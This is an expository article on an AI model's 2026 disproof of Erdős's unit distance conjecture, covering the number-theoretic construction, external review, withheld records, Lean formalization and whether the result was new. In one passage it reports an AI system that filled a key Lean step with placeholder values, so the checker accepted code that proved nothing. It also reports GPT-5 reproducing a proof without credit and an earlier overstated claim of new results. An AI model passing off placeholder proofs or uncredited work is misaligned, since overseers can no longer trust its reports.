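A "soft certificate", the report of a model's failed search, is useful only to the extent that the model would have found an existing solution. The DeepMind trial gives a rough idea of how reliably GPT-5 did this. Problems 333, 591, 705 and 992 have lower numbers than Problem 1079, which GPT-5 dealt with in October, so they were presumably on the list by then. Sawhney and Sellke had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem listed as open. Either it missed the published solutions to these four or the filtering discarded them. The search and filtering together therefore yielded at most ten of fourteen published solutions, or 71 per cent, and probably a smaller share, since there may be others that nobody has found yet.

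A search that finds seven in ten existing solutions is still worth running. Suppose one listed problem in ten has a forgotten solution. If the search finds nothing for a given problem, the chance that a solution exists drops from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. Repeating the search with a similar model would lower that chance by less, because the second model is likely to miss the same papers.

However, that estimate is for a problem chosen at random. If a model has just proved the result by a short, standard argument, an earlier solution is much more likely, because a mathematician could have found the same argument decades ago and mentioned it in passing. So a failed search is least reassuring when someone is about to announce a new proof.

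In January 2026, for example, Neel Somani obtained a proof of Problem 281 from an AI model, and at first nobody could find an earlier solution. Then a participant on Bloom's site realised that the solution follows almost immediately from an old theorem by Rogers. The theorem is apparently not available online and only a few later papers cite it, so a model searching the internet had little chance of finding it. Feng and colleagues note that the AI proof is still different from the one that uses Rogers's theorem.

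Better evidence that a problem is still open comes from people who have tried to solve it and would have heard if anyone had succeeded. Many such people had worked on the unit distance conjecture, and they were very unlikely to have missed an earlier disproof.

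## What the unit distance proof says and what had to be checked

In 1946 Erdős asked for the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give 8 such pairs, while a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. When OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof, it noted that in general a line gives n − 1 unit pairs and a square grid about 2n.

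### The grid and the conjecture

Shrinking a grid can give it more unit pairs. Only four whole-number vectors have length 1, so a grid point has at most four partners at that distance. Twelve have length 5. Four of these run along the axes, such as (5, 0), and the other eight combine 3 and 4, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns every pair at distance 5 into a unit pair, so a point can then have twelve partners.

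The grid has to be fairly large for this to help, since no two points of a three-by-three grid are 5 apart. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) gives the example of a 23-by-23 grid of 529 points. The grid has 1,848 unit pairs when it is scaled so that vectors of length √5, such as (1, 2), have length 1. The same count on the unscaled grid gives 1,012 pairs at distance 1 and 2,348 at distance 5.

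Erdős chose the distance so that as many vectors as possible have that length. Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares, such as 5 = 1 + 4 and 13 = 4 + 9. Multiplying the squared length by a new prime of this kind doubles the number of vectors. Eight vectors have squared length 5, sixteen have 65 (5 × 13), and thirty-two have 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17). But the vectors also get longer, so the grid needs more points. Balancing the two effects, Erdős obtained at least n^(1+c/log log n) unit pairs for some positive constant c. Because log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the extra exponent c/log log n shrinks towards zero.

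Erdős conjectured that nothing does essentially better, so the number of unit pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The conjecture would allow n log n unit pairs, but not n^1.01 for large n. In the companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Bloom traces the prize to 1982, when Erdős offered $300. By 1995 the offer was $500 for a proof or a disproof.

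Erdős could prove only that the number is at most of order n^(3/2). Two unit circles cross in at most two points, so for any two points of the set, at most two others are at distance 1 from both, and this limits the total. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to order n^(4/3) in 1984. By May 2026 nobody had improved the exponent in either the upper or the lower bound. Erdős's guess had some evidence behind it, because mathematicians had proved that for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, n points have at most about n log n unit pairs.

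### The theorem

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs. δ must be fixed because Erdős's grid also has more than n unit pairs, but its advantage in the exponent shrinks toward zero as the grid grows. A checker therefore had to make sure that δ does not depend on n. Infinitely many n are enough to disprove the conjecture, because it is about every large n.

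The model's prompt asked about a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the bound is n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C. A construction with n^(1+δ) unit pairs, for a fixed δ > 0, disproves both this version and the weaker one, which has the bound n^(1+o(1)). Fewer unit pairs are enough to disprove only the stronger version. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (Tao, 2026) describes a later construction, found with Anthropic's model Mythos, that gives n^(1+c/log log log n) unit pairs. This is more than the stronger version allows, but the extra exponent still tends to zero, so the construction doesn't disprove the weaker version.

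The model's original answer is less than three pages long. It relies on several theorems from algebraic number theory, which it cites by name or as standard results, without proving them. Checking it meant confirming that those theorems are correct as stated and apply in this case, and following the steps between them.

### Larger number systems

A grid point (a, b) can represent the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. These numbers are called the Gaussian integers, and multiplying a + bi by its conjugate, a − bi, gives its squared length. The number 5 is not prime among the Gaussian integers, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Erdős's vectors come from choosing one factor from each such conjugate pair and multiplying the chosen factors, so each new prime doubles the number of vectors.

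The new proof uses larger number systems. A number field is the set of all numbers that can be made from the fractions and certain roots by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. The field of the Gaussian integers has degree 2, and adding √3 gives a field of degree 4, whose members have the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3. In a field of degree D, a suitable prime splits into D factors, which form D/2 conjugate pairs, so one prime gives 2^(D/2) choices instead of two.

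Tao gives a rough calculation that shows why this helps. Suppose the construction uses t primes, all of size about T. It needs about T^(Dt/2) points, and each point has about 2^(Dt/2) partners. With n points, each therefore has about n^(log 2/log T) partners, and the exponent doesn't depend on the degree D. Erdős kept the degree at 2 and could increase n only by using more primes, so T had to grow and the exponent shrank. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and raises the degree instead, so n grows while T stays the same. A prime near 100 would add about 0.15 to the exponent if there were no losses elsewhere in the argument.

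Number theorists had already counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed field. The proof uses fields of growing degree, which Alon and colleagues identify as a novel ingredient. Since √3 and −√3 satisfy the same equation, replacing one with the other turns each number in a field containing √3 into another version of itself. In a field of high degree, each number has many such versions. The proof needs a field where a number with absolute value 1 in one version has absolute value 1 in all of them. To build one, it starts from a field L whose versions are all real and adds i. A checker had to confirm that the resulting field has this property.

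### A tower that never ends

In a field of large degree D, the advantage can be lost because the field's integers lie so far apart that few fit into a given region, or because unique factorisation into primes fails badly. The discriminant, a whole number attached to each field, controls both problems. The proof allows the discriminant to grow like A^D for some fixed number A, but in many families of fields it grows faster.

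An infinite class field tower avoids this. It is an endless chain of fields, each containing the one before, in which no prime ramifies from one field to the next. A prime ramifies when it acquires a repeated factor, as 2 does in the Gaussian integers, where it equals −i(1 + i)². Without further ramification, the D-th root of the discriminant stays the same at every level.

Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that such towers exist. The symmetries of a tower form a group. Mathematicians can describe this group by its generators, which combine to produce all the other symmetries, and its relations, the equations that the generators satisfy. If a group of the relevant type has d generators and at most d²/4 relations, the group is infinite and the tower never ends.

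The chosen primes must also split completely at every level, which adds relations. The model built its lowest field, of degree 3, from ℓ auxiliary primes, which gave at least ℓ − 1 generators and only slightly more relations than generators. The model then required about d²/100 primes to split. Each has three factors in the lowest field and so adds three relations, for a total of about 3d²/100, far below d²/4.

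Here a checker had to confirm the number of relations and that the new ones leave the number of generators unchanged, since otherwise d²/4 would fall. The model kept the number of generators unchanged by picking primes that already split in the first layer of the tower. It also had to keep the fields real. A real field can become complex only through a symmetry of order 2, and the model's towers have no such symmetry because each level has degree a power of 3 over the lowest field. These methods were all standard, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had even built towers in which infinitely many primes split.

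### Numbers of absolute value 1

In most large fields, a prime factors into ideals rather than numbers. Ideals are sets of numbers that multiply much as factors do. They fall into a finite number of classes, and the quotient of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number. If L has degree f, then t split primes provide tf conjugate pairs of ideals, and choosing one from each pair gives 2^(tf) products. If there are h classes, at least one contains 2^(tf)/h or more of the products by the pigeonhole principle, just as sorting ten letters into three pigeonholes puts at least four in one of them.

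Dividing these products by one of them gives many numbers α, and each α divided by its conjugate has absolute value 1. In the Gaussian integers, for example, α = 2 + i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the integer grid vector (3, 4) divided by 5.

A checker had to confirm that different products give different numbers, which follows from the powers of the prime ideals in each, and that the denominators stay bounded as the degree grows. The most important comparison is between 2^(tf) and h. Minkowski's standard bound on ideals gives h ≤ H^f, where H depends on the discriminant but not on f. As ℓ increases, log H grows roughly like ℓ log ℓ, while t grows like ℓ², so t log 2 exceeds log H for large enough ℓ. The number of usable α then grows exponentially with f.

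Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument for another problem, but they needed only one number, while this proof requires very many. Alon and colleagues regard their version of this step, together with the geometric step that follows, as the proof's key novelty.

### From the lattice to the plane

The integers of a large field crowd together in the plane, so the proof cannot use them directly as points. For instance, 2 − √3 is about 0.27, so its powers approach zero, while the powers of its other version, 2 + √3 (about 3.73), grow. The proof therefore uses f versions of each number, one from each conjugate pair, as coordinates in a space of f complex dimensions. There the integers form a lattice, a regular grid with a minimum distance between points. Allowing the fixed denominator from the previous step makes the lattice finer but still regular.

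The next step keeps only the lattice points in a window, where every coordinate lies within a disc of radius R. Adding one of the numbers of absolute value 1 moves a point by exactly one unit in every coordinate. The share of these moves that stay inside the window is ρ^f, where ρ is less than 1 but approaches 1 as R increases. With R large enough, losing the other moves cancels less than half of the exponential gain. Averaging over all positions of the lattice shows that at least one position matches or exceeds this estimate.

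Finally, the proof keeps only the first coordinate of each point. This places the points in the plane, and each move becomes a segment of length 1. No two points land on the same spot, because their difference is a non-zero number, and every version of a non-zero number is also non-zero.

The number γ = t log 2 − log H is positive, and the set has at least ½e^(γf/2) unit pairs per point. The lattice points are separated by a minimum distance, so at most e^(Bf) of them fit in the window, for some constant B. For large f, these bounds give at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs among the n points, with δ = γ/(4B). A checker had to confirm that γ, B and R do not depend on f, and that the argument accounts for counting each segment in both directions. The averaging and packing arguments are standard.

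### A worked example

Alon and colleagues use a simpler version of the construction, with towers built on square roots and a single split prime, 101. Only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 ramify in the tower, and adding i makes 2 ramify as well. The first layer contains the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33, which are independent and correspond to five generators.

For 101 to split completely in this layer, each of the five numbers must be the remainder when some square is divided by 101. All five are, since 45² leaves 5, 35² leaves 13, 44² leaves 17, 18² leaves 21 and 29² leaves 33. 10² leaves 100, which is equivalent to −1, so 101 also splits once i is added.

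The tower has at most five relations to begin with, and requiring 101 to split at every level adds one. The condition for an infinite tower is then

5 + 1 ≤ 5²/4, or 6 ≤ 6.25.

The inequality holds only narrowly. Without the prime 17 there would be four generators and up to five relations, and 5 is more than 4²/4. A second split prime would raise the number of relations to seven, which is also too many.

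Because 101 is the only split prime, there are too few products unless its factors may appear in high powers. Dividing k factors within each conjugate pair gives k + 1 choices per pair instead of two. The product of the ramified primes, including 2, is 510,510, which bounds the D-th root of the discriminant. To outweigh all the losses, k + 1 must exceed 18 × 510,510³/π, or about 7.6 × 10^17.

The resulting exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. It is so close to 1 partly because Alon and colleagues took the smallest k that works, so the gain exceeds the losses only through rounding up. Putting a k about 2.7 times larger into their formula gives an excess of about 2.6 × 10^−20. But any positive excess disproves the conjecture, and they were not trying for a large one. With their δ, n^δ does not reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits, so nobody could have tested this construction by plotting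 points and counting pairs.

### Better exponents

*An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raises the exponent to about 1.014. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, achieved much of this by no longer requiring primes to split completely. The smallest primes that meet that requirement tend to be very large, and large primes weaken the construction. Without it, he could use 2, 3, 5 and other small primes. He also reduced the loss from ideal classes. His choice of 13 ramified primes and 22 primes to supply the factors exactly meets his version of the condition for an infinite tower: 13 + 22 + 1 = 36 = 12²/4.

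Others began improving his figures within a day of the announcement. The table combines results from Emmerich and from *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online record of the known bounds.

| Exponent | Who found it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38 | Alon and colleagues | One split prime and the simplest choices |
| 1.0141 | Sawin | Small primes that need not split completely |
| 1.0152 | Emmerich | A computer search with Sawin's 13 ramified primes |
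| 1.0318 | mlewko, on Bloom's site | 74 ramified primes, with data from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
| 1.0358 | Naslund, on MathOverflow, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Sharper estimates at several steps and 39 ramified primes |

Emmerich also mentions reports from June 2026 of exponents just above 1.036. Sawin showed that this form of the argument cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, whatever fields and primes one chooses.

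Erdős's grid is still the better construction for smaller sets. According to Tao, the constant c in Erdős's bound can be arbitrarily close to log 2. At face value, the formulas imply that n^1.0141 overtakes the grid only when n has about 10^21 digits, and n^1.0358 when n has about a hundred million digits.

In July 2026 Tao thought the upper bound of order n^(4/3) would be extremely difficult to improve. It is the best possible bound if a parabola replaces the unit circle, so a better one would have to use something special about circles. *Erdős Distance Results for k-Degenerate Graphs with m Edges* (Barnwal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI had lowered the bound to order n^(4/3−σ) for some fixed positive σ. The true exponent therefore lies strictly between 1 and 4/3.

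## How OpenAI had the proof checked before announcing it

In May 2026, OpenAI claimed that the proof was correct, that nobody had settled the question before, and that its own model had produced the proof. Each claim requires a different check. Anyone who knows enough algebraic number theory can check the first by reading the proof. Checking the second requires people who know the problem's history, and checking the third requires access to the model or to records of what it did. In October, the mathematics was never in doubt, because the solutions were in published papers that Sawhney and Sellke had read. Weil's mistake was to say that the problems had been unsolved and that OpenAI's model had solved them.

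### Two weeks in May

OpenAI obtained the proof while evaluating a new general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, published the day after the announcement, places this about two weeks earlier, around 7 May. That date fits the companion paper's bibliography, which records a visit to Bloom's page for the unit distance problem on 9 May, so somebody was probably writing up the background by then.

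Sellke and Sawhney, who had run the October searches and by then both worked at OpenAI, asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved, in particular the infinite class field towers of Golod and Shafarevich. Litt writes in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that he soon convinced himself the proof was correct. He then spent much of the following weekend thinking about variants and improvements.

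Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France and Cambridge, heard the news from Bubeck on a video call late one afternoon, but mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He expected a proof to need a major new idea, and he spent the evening considering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". The next morning he was relieved to learn, from an email to him and his co-authors on the companion paper, that the result was a disproof. Weil had similarly misread Sellke's update in October, but he announced his version publicly before anyone could correct him.

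Litt gives no dates, so he may have started checking before or after that email. The nine then wrote the companion paper. OpenAI had asked for their comments but, according to Scientific American, was not directly involved in the writing. Bloom credits both OpenAI's researchers and his co-authors with significantly improving the model's proof. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI's staff also edited the company's own paper.

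### What each reviewer could judge

OpenAI said in its announcement that "a group of external mathematicians" had checked the proof. The group as a whole had, but its members had different expertise, and some lacked the knowledge to check the hardest part.

Litt, Will Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood all work in or close to number theory, and could judge the towers, the ideals and the class numbers. Most of them knew little about the geometric problem. Shankar and Wood had never come across it, and Litt had only seen it on Bloom's site. This hardly mattered for checking correctness, since the geometric steps are standard.

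Noga Alon and Bloom already knew the problem. Alon had heard Erdős mention it many times in lectures, and he thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. On 16 April, about a month before the announcement, Bloom had included it in a blog post called "Top 10 Erdős Problems". He wrote the post because AI solutions to much easier problems had led some people to assume that all of Erdős's questions were trivial. So in May Bloom, who owns the list of Erdős problems, was personally vouching that this one had been open, which was much stronger evidence than a label on a web page. Tsimerman had also looked for a counterexample, at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, and hadn't found one.

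Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to give a detailed assessment. He instead gives his opinion on how much the result matters and what it suggests about AI. He writes that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. Editors usually ask for a quick opinion to find out whether a result is important enough to send to referees, who then check the proof. His endorsement, which journalists quoted widely, is therefore good evidence that the result is important but very little evidence that the proof is correct.

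### The companion paper as a form of review

The nine mathematicians signed and published their comments, whereas journal referees normally send the editor a private, anonymous report. They also wrote out a complete proof, using the simpler version with a single split prime that Sawin thought of after reading the model's argument. Because this proof is self-contained, the theorem would still be proved even if someone found a gap in OpenAI's version. Bloom says there was no such gap and calls the model's original proof "completely valid".

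The reviewers' second proof also shows that they understood the first. For instance, they called the model's way of balancing its split primes against the ramified ones "unnecessarily subtle", because a published result of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna allows as many split primes as one likes. A reader who had only checked each line would have had no reason to notice this.

The argument fits in a few pages and assumes about one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory, which Wang says made the verification "relatively smooth". He thinks people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer. The procedure is therefore harder to repeat for longer proofs. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked and that no human will read. A company could probably still persuade nine leading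 mathematicians to read one of those if the problem were famous enough, but not within two weeks.

Wood writes that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct argument, and that mathematicians are not sufficiently prepared for this. The best protection in May was probably that several specialists rebuilt the argument themselves instead of asking whether it sounded right.

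The companion paper includes criticism. Wood objects that OpenAI's paper fails to cite closely related earlier work. Wang asks whether mathematicians who post their papers freely online ever meant AI companies to get headlines, and possibly money, from them. Bloom expects some geometers to be disappointed by how little they will learn from the construction. OpenAI linked to the companion paper but quoted it selectively in its announcement. It included Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something, but ended the quotation just before his paragraph about disappointment.

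### What OpenAI released and what it withheld

OpenAI published the proof, the companion paper and an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. The abridged version runs to more than 75,000 words, roughly the length of the first Harry Potter book, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026). OpenAI also published the results of a follow-up test that measured how often its models solved the same problem when given different amounts of computing power.

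In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the model or say what the original run cost. It also did not say how many problems were in the "collection" or how many false proofs the model had produced for the others. Wood mentions this gap, since a single success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Epoch AI has similar complaints about company announcements in general and proposes benchmarks that fix the problems in advance and report every result. OpenAI did disclose a cost for ten later results, announced in August, saying it had spent less than $2,000 on each (Willison, 2026).

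Accounts differ on whether anyone outside OpenAI saw the model's full output. Shankar's comments could suggest that he did, because he writes that a significant majority of the model's thoughts went into building a counterexample. Scientific American, however, reported that external experts had seen only an edited version of the chain of thought, not the original output. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* likewise says OpenAI published a "rewritten summary".

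The documents support the two magazines' accounts. In a footnote, Alon and colleagues say that "AI proof" means a file that the model generated "in one shot" and that people then refined, for exposition only, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The reviewers therefore worked from an edited proof. OpenAI calls the published chain of thought abridged, and none of the nine claims to have read a longer one, so it is safest to read Shankar's remark about the majority of the thoughts as describing the abridged version. The unedited reasoning, which Scientific American puts at hundreds of pages, remains private.

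Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, criticised the secrecy in a New York Times interview quoted by Smithsonian magazine. He said OpenAI had withheld "basic information needed to assess the scientific meaning of the result" and had disclosed nothing about its methods, the human-written prompts, the training data or the computing resources. Simanaitis (2026) quotes another part of the interview, in which Ochigame suggests that the timing was perhaps no coincidence, given what AI companies tell investors.

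Ochigame had co-organised the workshop behind the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. In a statement that the newsletter Silicon Reckoner reproduces, he also worries about closed access and inadequate attribution.

Ochigame's "nothing" is too strong, since the abridged chain of thought shows many of the approaches the model tried and dropped, and the follow-up test gives some information about computing. But Ochigame is right about the training data and the cost, and both matter for what can be concluded about AI from the result. The material OpenAI released doesn't show whether the model was lucky or whether a university could afford to do the same. These gaps don't affect whether the theorem is true. Smithsonian magazine prints no reply from OpenAI, and the company does not seem to have answered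 Ochigame publicly.

### How independent the reviewers were

OpenAI chose the people who reviewed its work. One of them, Gowers, had co-written the November 2025 report by Bubeck and colleagues. The companion paper's acknowledgements list the authors' grants, as is usual in mathematics, but do not mention that he co-wrote the report. Tsimerman, who wrote in May that he would accept the proof for any journal, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. Quanta Magazine reports that he did so on the day he received the Fields Medal. It is not publicly known whether he was already talking to the company in May. An editor who knew of such ties would probably have looked for other referees.

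On the other hand, Bloom had publicly rebuked OpenAI seven months earlier, and Wood and Wang used the companion paper to criticise the company, so these three were not people who would only praise the result.

The nine reviewers' ties matter least for their judgment that the proof is correct, because the proof is public and others could check it themselves. Within a day, other mathematicians were improving the exponent, which meant going through the argument to find steps that could be tightened. They would probably have noticed an error in one of the main steps, and exposing it would have brought the finder a good deal of attention.

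The reviewers' ties matter more for their judgements of importance, which readers cannot check line by line. But their main claim is supported by a 2005 book on research problems in discrete geometry, by Peter Brass, William Moser and János Pach, published before there was any AI result to promote. It calls the question "possibly the best known" in combinatorial geometry.

More independent reviewers would not have helped verify that the model had produced the proof. OpenAI held the model and the full records, so the nine reviewers had to rely on the company's account of where the file came from. An outside auditor with access to the logs could have checked that account, but OpenAI does not mention one.

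### From nine readers to a computer-checked proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, took up the proof assistant Lean after realising that he "no longer trusted many human mathematicians" on technical details. He recalls in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that his first question about the disproof was whether it had a Lean version, which it did not have on 20 May.

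Writing a formal proof in Lean was hard because the proof, though short, relies on theorems that take much longer to prove. Buzzard estimates that proving the number theory behind the towers takes more than 100 pages, and Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, contained very little of it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system's attempt. The system was not allowed to assume missing theorems, so it represented a number field by a dummy record and completed the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, but the code did not prove the actual mathematical step. The system then stalled because the later geometric steps needed actual number fields.

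Logical Intelligence, a company that Buzzard says Yann LeCun co-founded, got further by allowing a few assumptions. On 26 May its chief science officer, Michael Freedman, wrote to Buzzard that its system had put all of OpenAI's paper into Lean. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), the system started with about 30 unproved theorems and reduced them to two, both from the 1960s. One is the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, which gives the condition for an infinite tower. The other, by Shafarevich, limits the number of relations that a tower's group can have. For the real, degree-3 field at the bottom of the model's tower, that limit is d + 2.

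Buzzard found errors in how the first version stated the assumed theorems, and the company's system corrected them. Lean could not have caught these errors because it does not check whether an assumed theorem matches the textbook version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports another formalization, by a different system, that assumes the same two results but uses 14,831 lines of code, compared with 33,087 in Logical Intelligence's.

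On 26 June, Boris Alexeev, by then working at OpenAI, announced that he had guided the company's new model, Sol, to a complete formalization that dropped those assumptions and relied only on the axioms of mathematics. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. By comparison, Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. Buzzard, who as recently as 2025 had thought this part of number theory was beyond Lean's reach, ran the code in isolation on his own machine and confirmed that it proved some of the hard theorems.

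Alexeev works for OpenAI, whose result he was checking, but this matters much less than it would if he were judging the proof himself, because anyone can run the code in plby's repository, *Erdos90*. The repository includes the version submitted to lean-eval, a public collection of Lean challenges, where Morrison had already posted the theorem as an unsolved problem (*Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*). Morrison's formal statement of the theorem is only a few lines long, so a sceptic can compare it with the conjecture and let the computer check the other million lines.

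Another Lean project with a similar name, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, instead verifies a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge that refutes only the stronger form of the conjecture.

No journal appears to have published OpenAI's proof by early December 2026, although two of the nine reviewers had said they would recommend or accept it. Referees could add little on correctness now that a complete Lean proof exists, but they might well have asked for the missing references, which Lean does not check.

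The two announcements differed as follows.

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A list of ten problem numbers in Sellke's post | A full proof, a companion paper with its own proof, and an abridged chain of thought |
| Reviewers | Sawhney and Sellke checked the references; nobody outside the project reviewed Weil's post | Nine outside mathematicians whom OpenAI had approached |
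| Timing | Weil posted, and admitted his mistake, within three hours of Sellke's update | OpenAI waited about two weeks after obtaining the proof; a complete Lean proof followed five weeks after the announcement |
| Wording | GPT-5 "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" | "An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry" |

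## Whether the result was new and the model's own

The ten solutions that GPT-5 located in October 2025 were correct but not new. A complete Lean proof of the unit distance result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI didn't repeat its October mistake. Whether it did depends partly on what "new" means.

A theorem is new if nobody has proved it before. A proof can be new even when the theorem is old. The AI proof of Problem 281, for example, differs from the one based on Rogers's theorem. The ideas in a proof are new if nobody has used them before, even for another purpose. A proof is new to the model if the model worked it out instead of recalling it from training or copying it from a web page. Aletheia's construction for Problem 935 was probably new to Aletheia, although van Doorn had already posted it. The October solutions were not new in any of these senses.

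### Why a forgotten disproof is very unlikely

The unit distance proof is less than three pages long and combines standard theorems. AI proofs of that kind have often turned out to have a predecessor, but those predecessors went unnoticed because few people cared about the questions they answered. By contrast, anyone who disproved the unit distance conjecture could have claimed $500 and the attention of a whole field. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) compares the problem with Erdős's distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have. Mathematicians had made extensive progress on distinct distances, while many papers on unit distances had brought little improvement. The mathematicians who wrote those papers would very probably have heard of an earlier disproof.

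Most of them also believed the conjecture, so few people were looking for a disproof, and one would have attracted a lot of attention. Gowers writes in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The unit distance conjecture implies Erdős's conjecture on distinct distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had since proved, and Gowers took this as a sign that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too.

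A more realistic worry is that a number theorist had already proved something that implies the disproof without knowing of Erdős's question, as happened with Problem 515. The companion paper is good evidence against this, because six of its authors work in or near number theory and it lists the closest earlier results they know. None of these results gives the exponential growth in numbers of absolute value 1 that the proof needs. One of the six, Sawin, describes OpenAI's theorem as "drastically improving on the best previous lower bound". Since May, nobody seems to have found an earlier disproof, whereas a user of Bloom's site found the old answer to Problem 333 within hours. The theorem is almost certainly new, and if it is, the proof must be new too.

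### Earlier ideas in the proof

It is harder to say whether the ideas were new. Alon and colleagues write that the proof relies crucially on ideas that can be attributed, at least in retrospect, to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, to Golod and Shafarevich, and to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. They trace the pigeonhole step to an idea that Ellenberg and Venkatesh shared with Michel and Soundararajan. They also note that Lenstra had used infinite class field towers to build error-correcting codes, and Litsyn and Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres.

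| Step in the proof | Earlier work | What differed in the model's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting ideals into classes to obtain numbers with a bounded denominator | Ellenberg and Venkatesh | They needed one such number; the proof needs exponentially many |
| Infinite towers in which chosen primes split | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | A weaker form of their method was enough |
| Lattices built from infinite towers | Lenstra; Litsyn and Tsfasman | Their problems were already high-dimensional; the proof projects the lattice onto the plane |
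| Counting numbers of absolute value 1 | Several authors, in a fixed field | The degree of the field grows |

Wood's complaint about missing citations concerns work like this. If a human had written the paper, she argues, readers would assume the author had not known the earlier papers, because mathematicians are expected to cite work that influenced them. Readers can't assume this of a language model, which is in some sense familiar with all of them. She told Scientific American that it "would be professional malpractice" for a human who knew the results not to credit them.

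Wood's objection is correct about the model's original answer, which OpenAI reproduces word for word. That answer cites no papers, but it doesn't present the tower as the model's own invention. It starts from "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting" and names Shafarevich, Chebotarev and Minkowski where it uses their theorems. It gives no source for the pigeonhole step. OpenAI's staff later added references, and their version describes the tower as a special case of a method that Hajir and Maire published in 2001. This gives some of the credit Wood wants, and she may have been commenting on an earlier draft.

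This case is still very different from the clique question, where GPT-5 reproduced Alon's entire proof without naming him. In May the model used uncredited ideas to prove a result nobody had proved before.

The best candidate for a new idea is letting the degree of the field grow. Sawin explains that this was hard to think of because any fixed field, even with the best choice of primes, only gives Erdős's bound again. Someone who tried one field after another would see no real improvement, and so would have no reason to try an infinite sequence of them.

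Arul Shankar concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas", and OpenAI quoted this in its announcement. He explains that fixing the primes and varying the field is a familiar move in arithmetic statistics, a branch of number theory, but that using a tower of fields is much less common. Bubeck, who works for OpenAI, was more modest, telling Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The two assessments are compatible, because the model could connect tools that others had invented in an original way.

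### Whether people could have found it

Bloom lists four things that had to come together for a human to find the construction. A good mathematician would have had to:

1. spend a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture;
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. think it worth a great deal of effort to extend Erdős's construction to other number fields; and
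4. know enough class field theory, the subject the towers come from, to see that existing results could supply the fields.

Tsimerman came close when he briefly searched for a counterexample using number fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He also warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once someone has completed it.

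Wood thinks that a group with the nine authors' combined expertise would have found a counterexample if it had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on the search as the authors spent on the model's proof. She adds that without that proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

Her scenario gives the experts a lot of help, since they would already know to look for a counterexample and to invite number theorists. Gowers suggests judging a proof's difficulty roughly by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. That is only one bit of information, but it helps more than one bit usually would because nearly everyone expected the conjecture to be true. The second hint is to generalise Erdős's grid, and a third, suggested by Sawin, is to let the degree grow while keeping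 the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the full series would be fairly short, and guesses that Guth and Katz's proof would have needed a much longer one.

Wood's claim seems plausible, though Tsimerman's failed attempt is mild evidence against it. Nobody can now test it on the same people, because they have seen the answer. If Wood is right, the proof was easier to find than the 80 years it took would suggest, but it is still new. Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something, but he suspects such cases are not rare.

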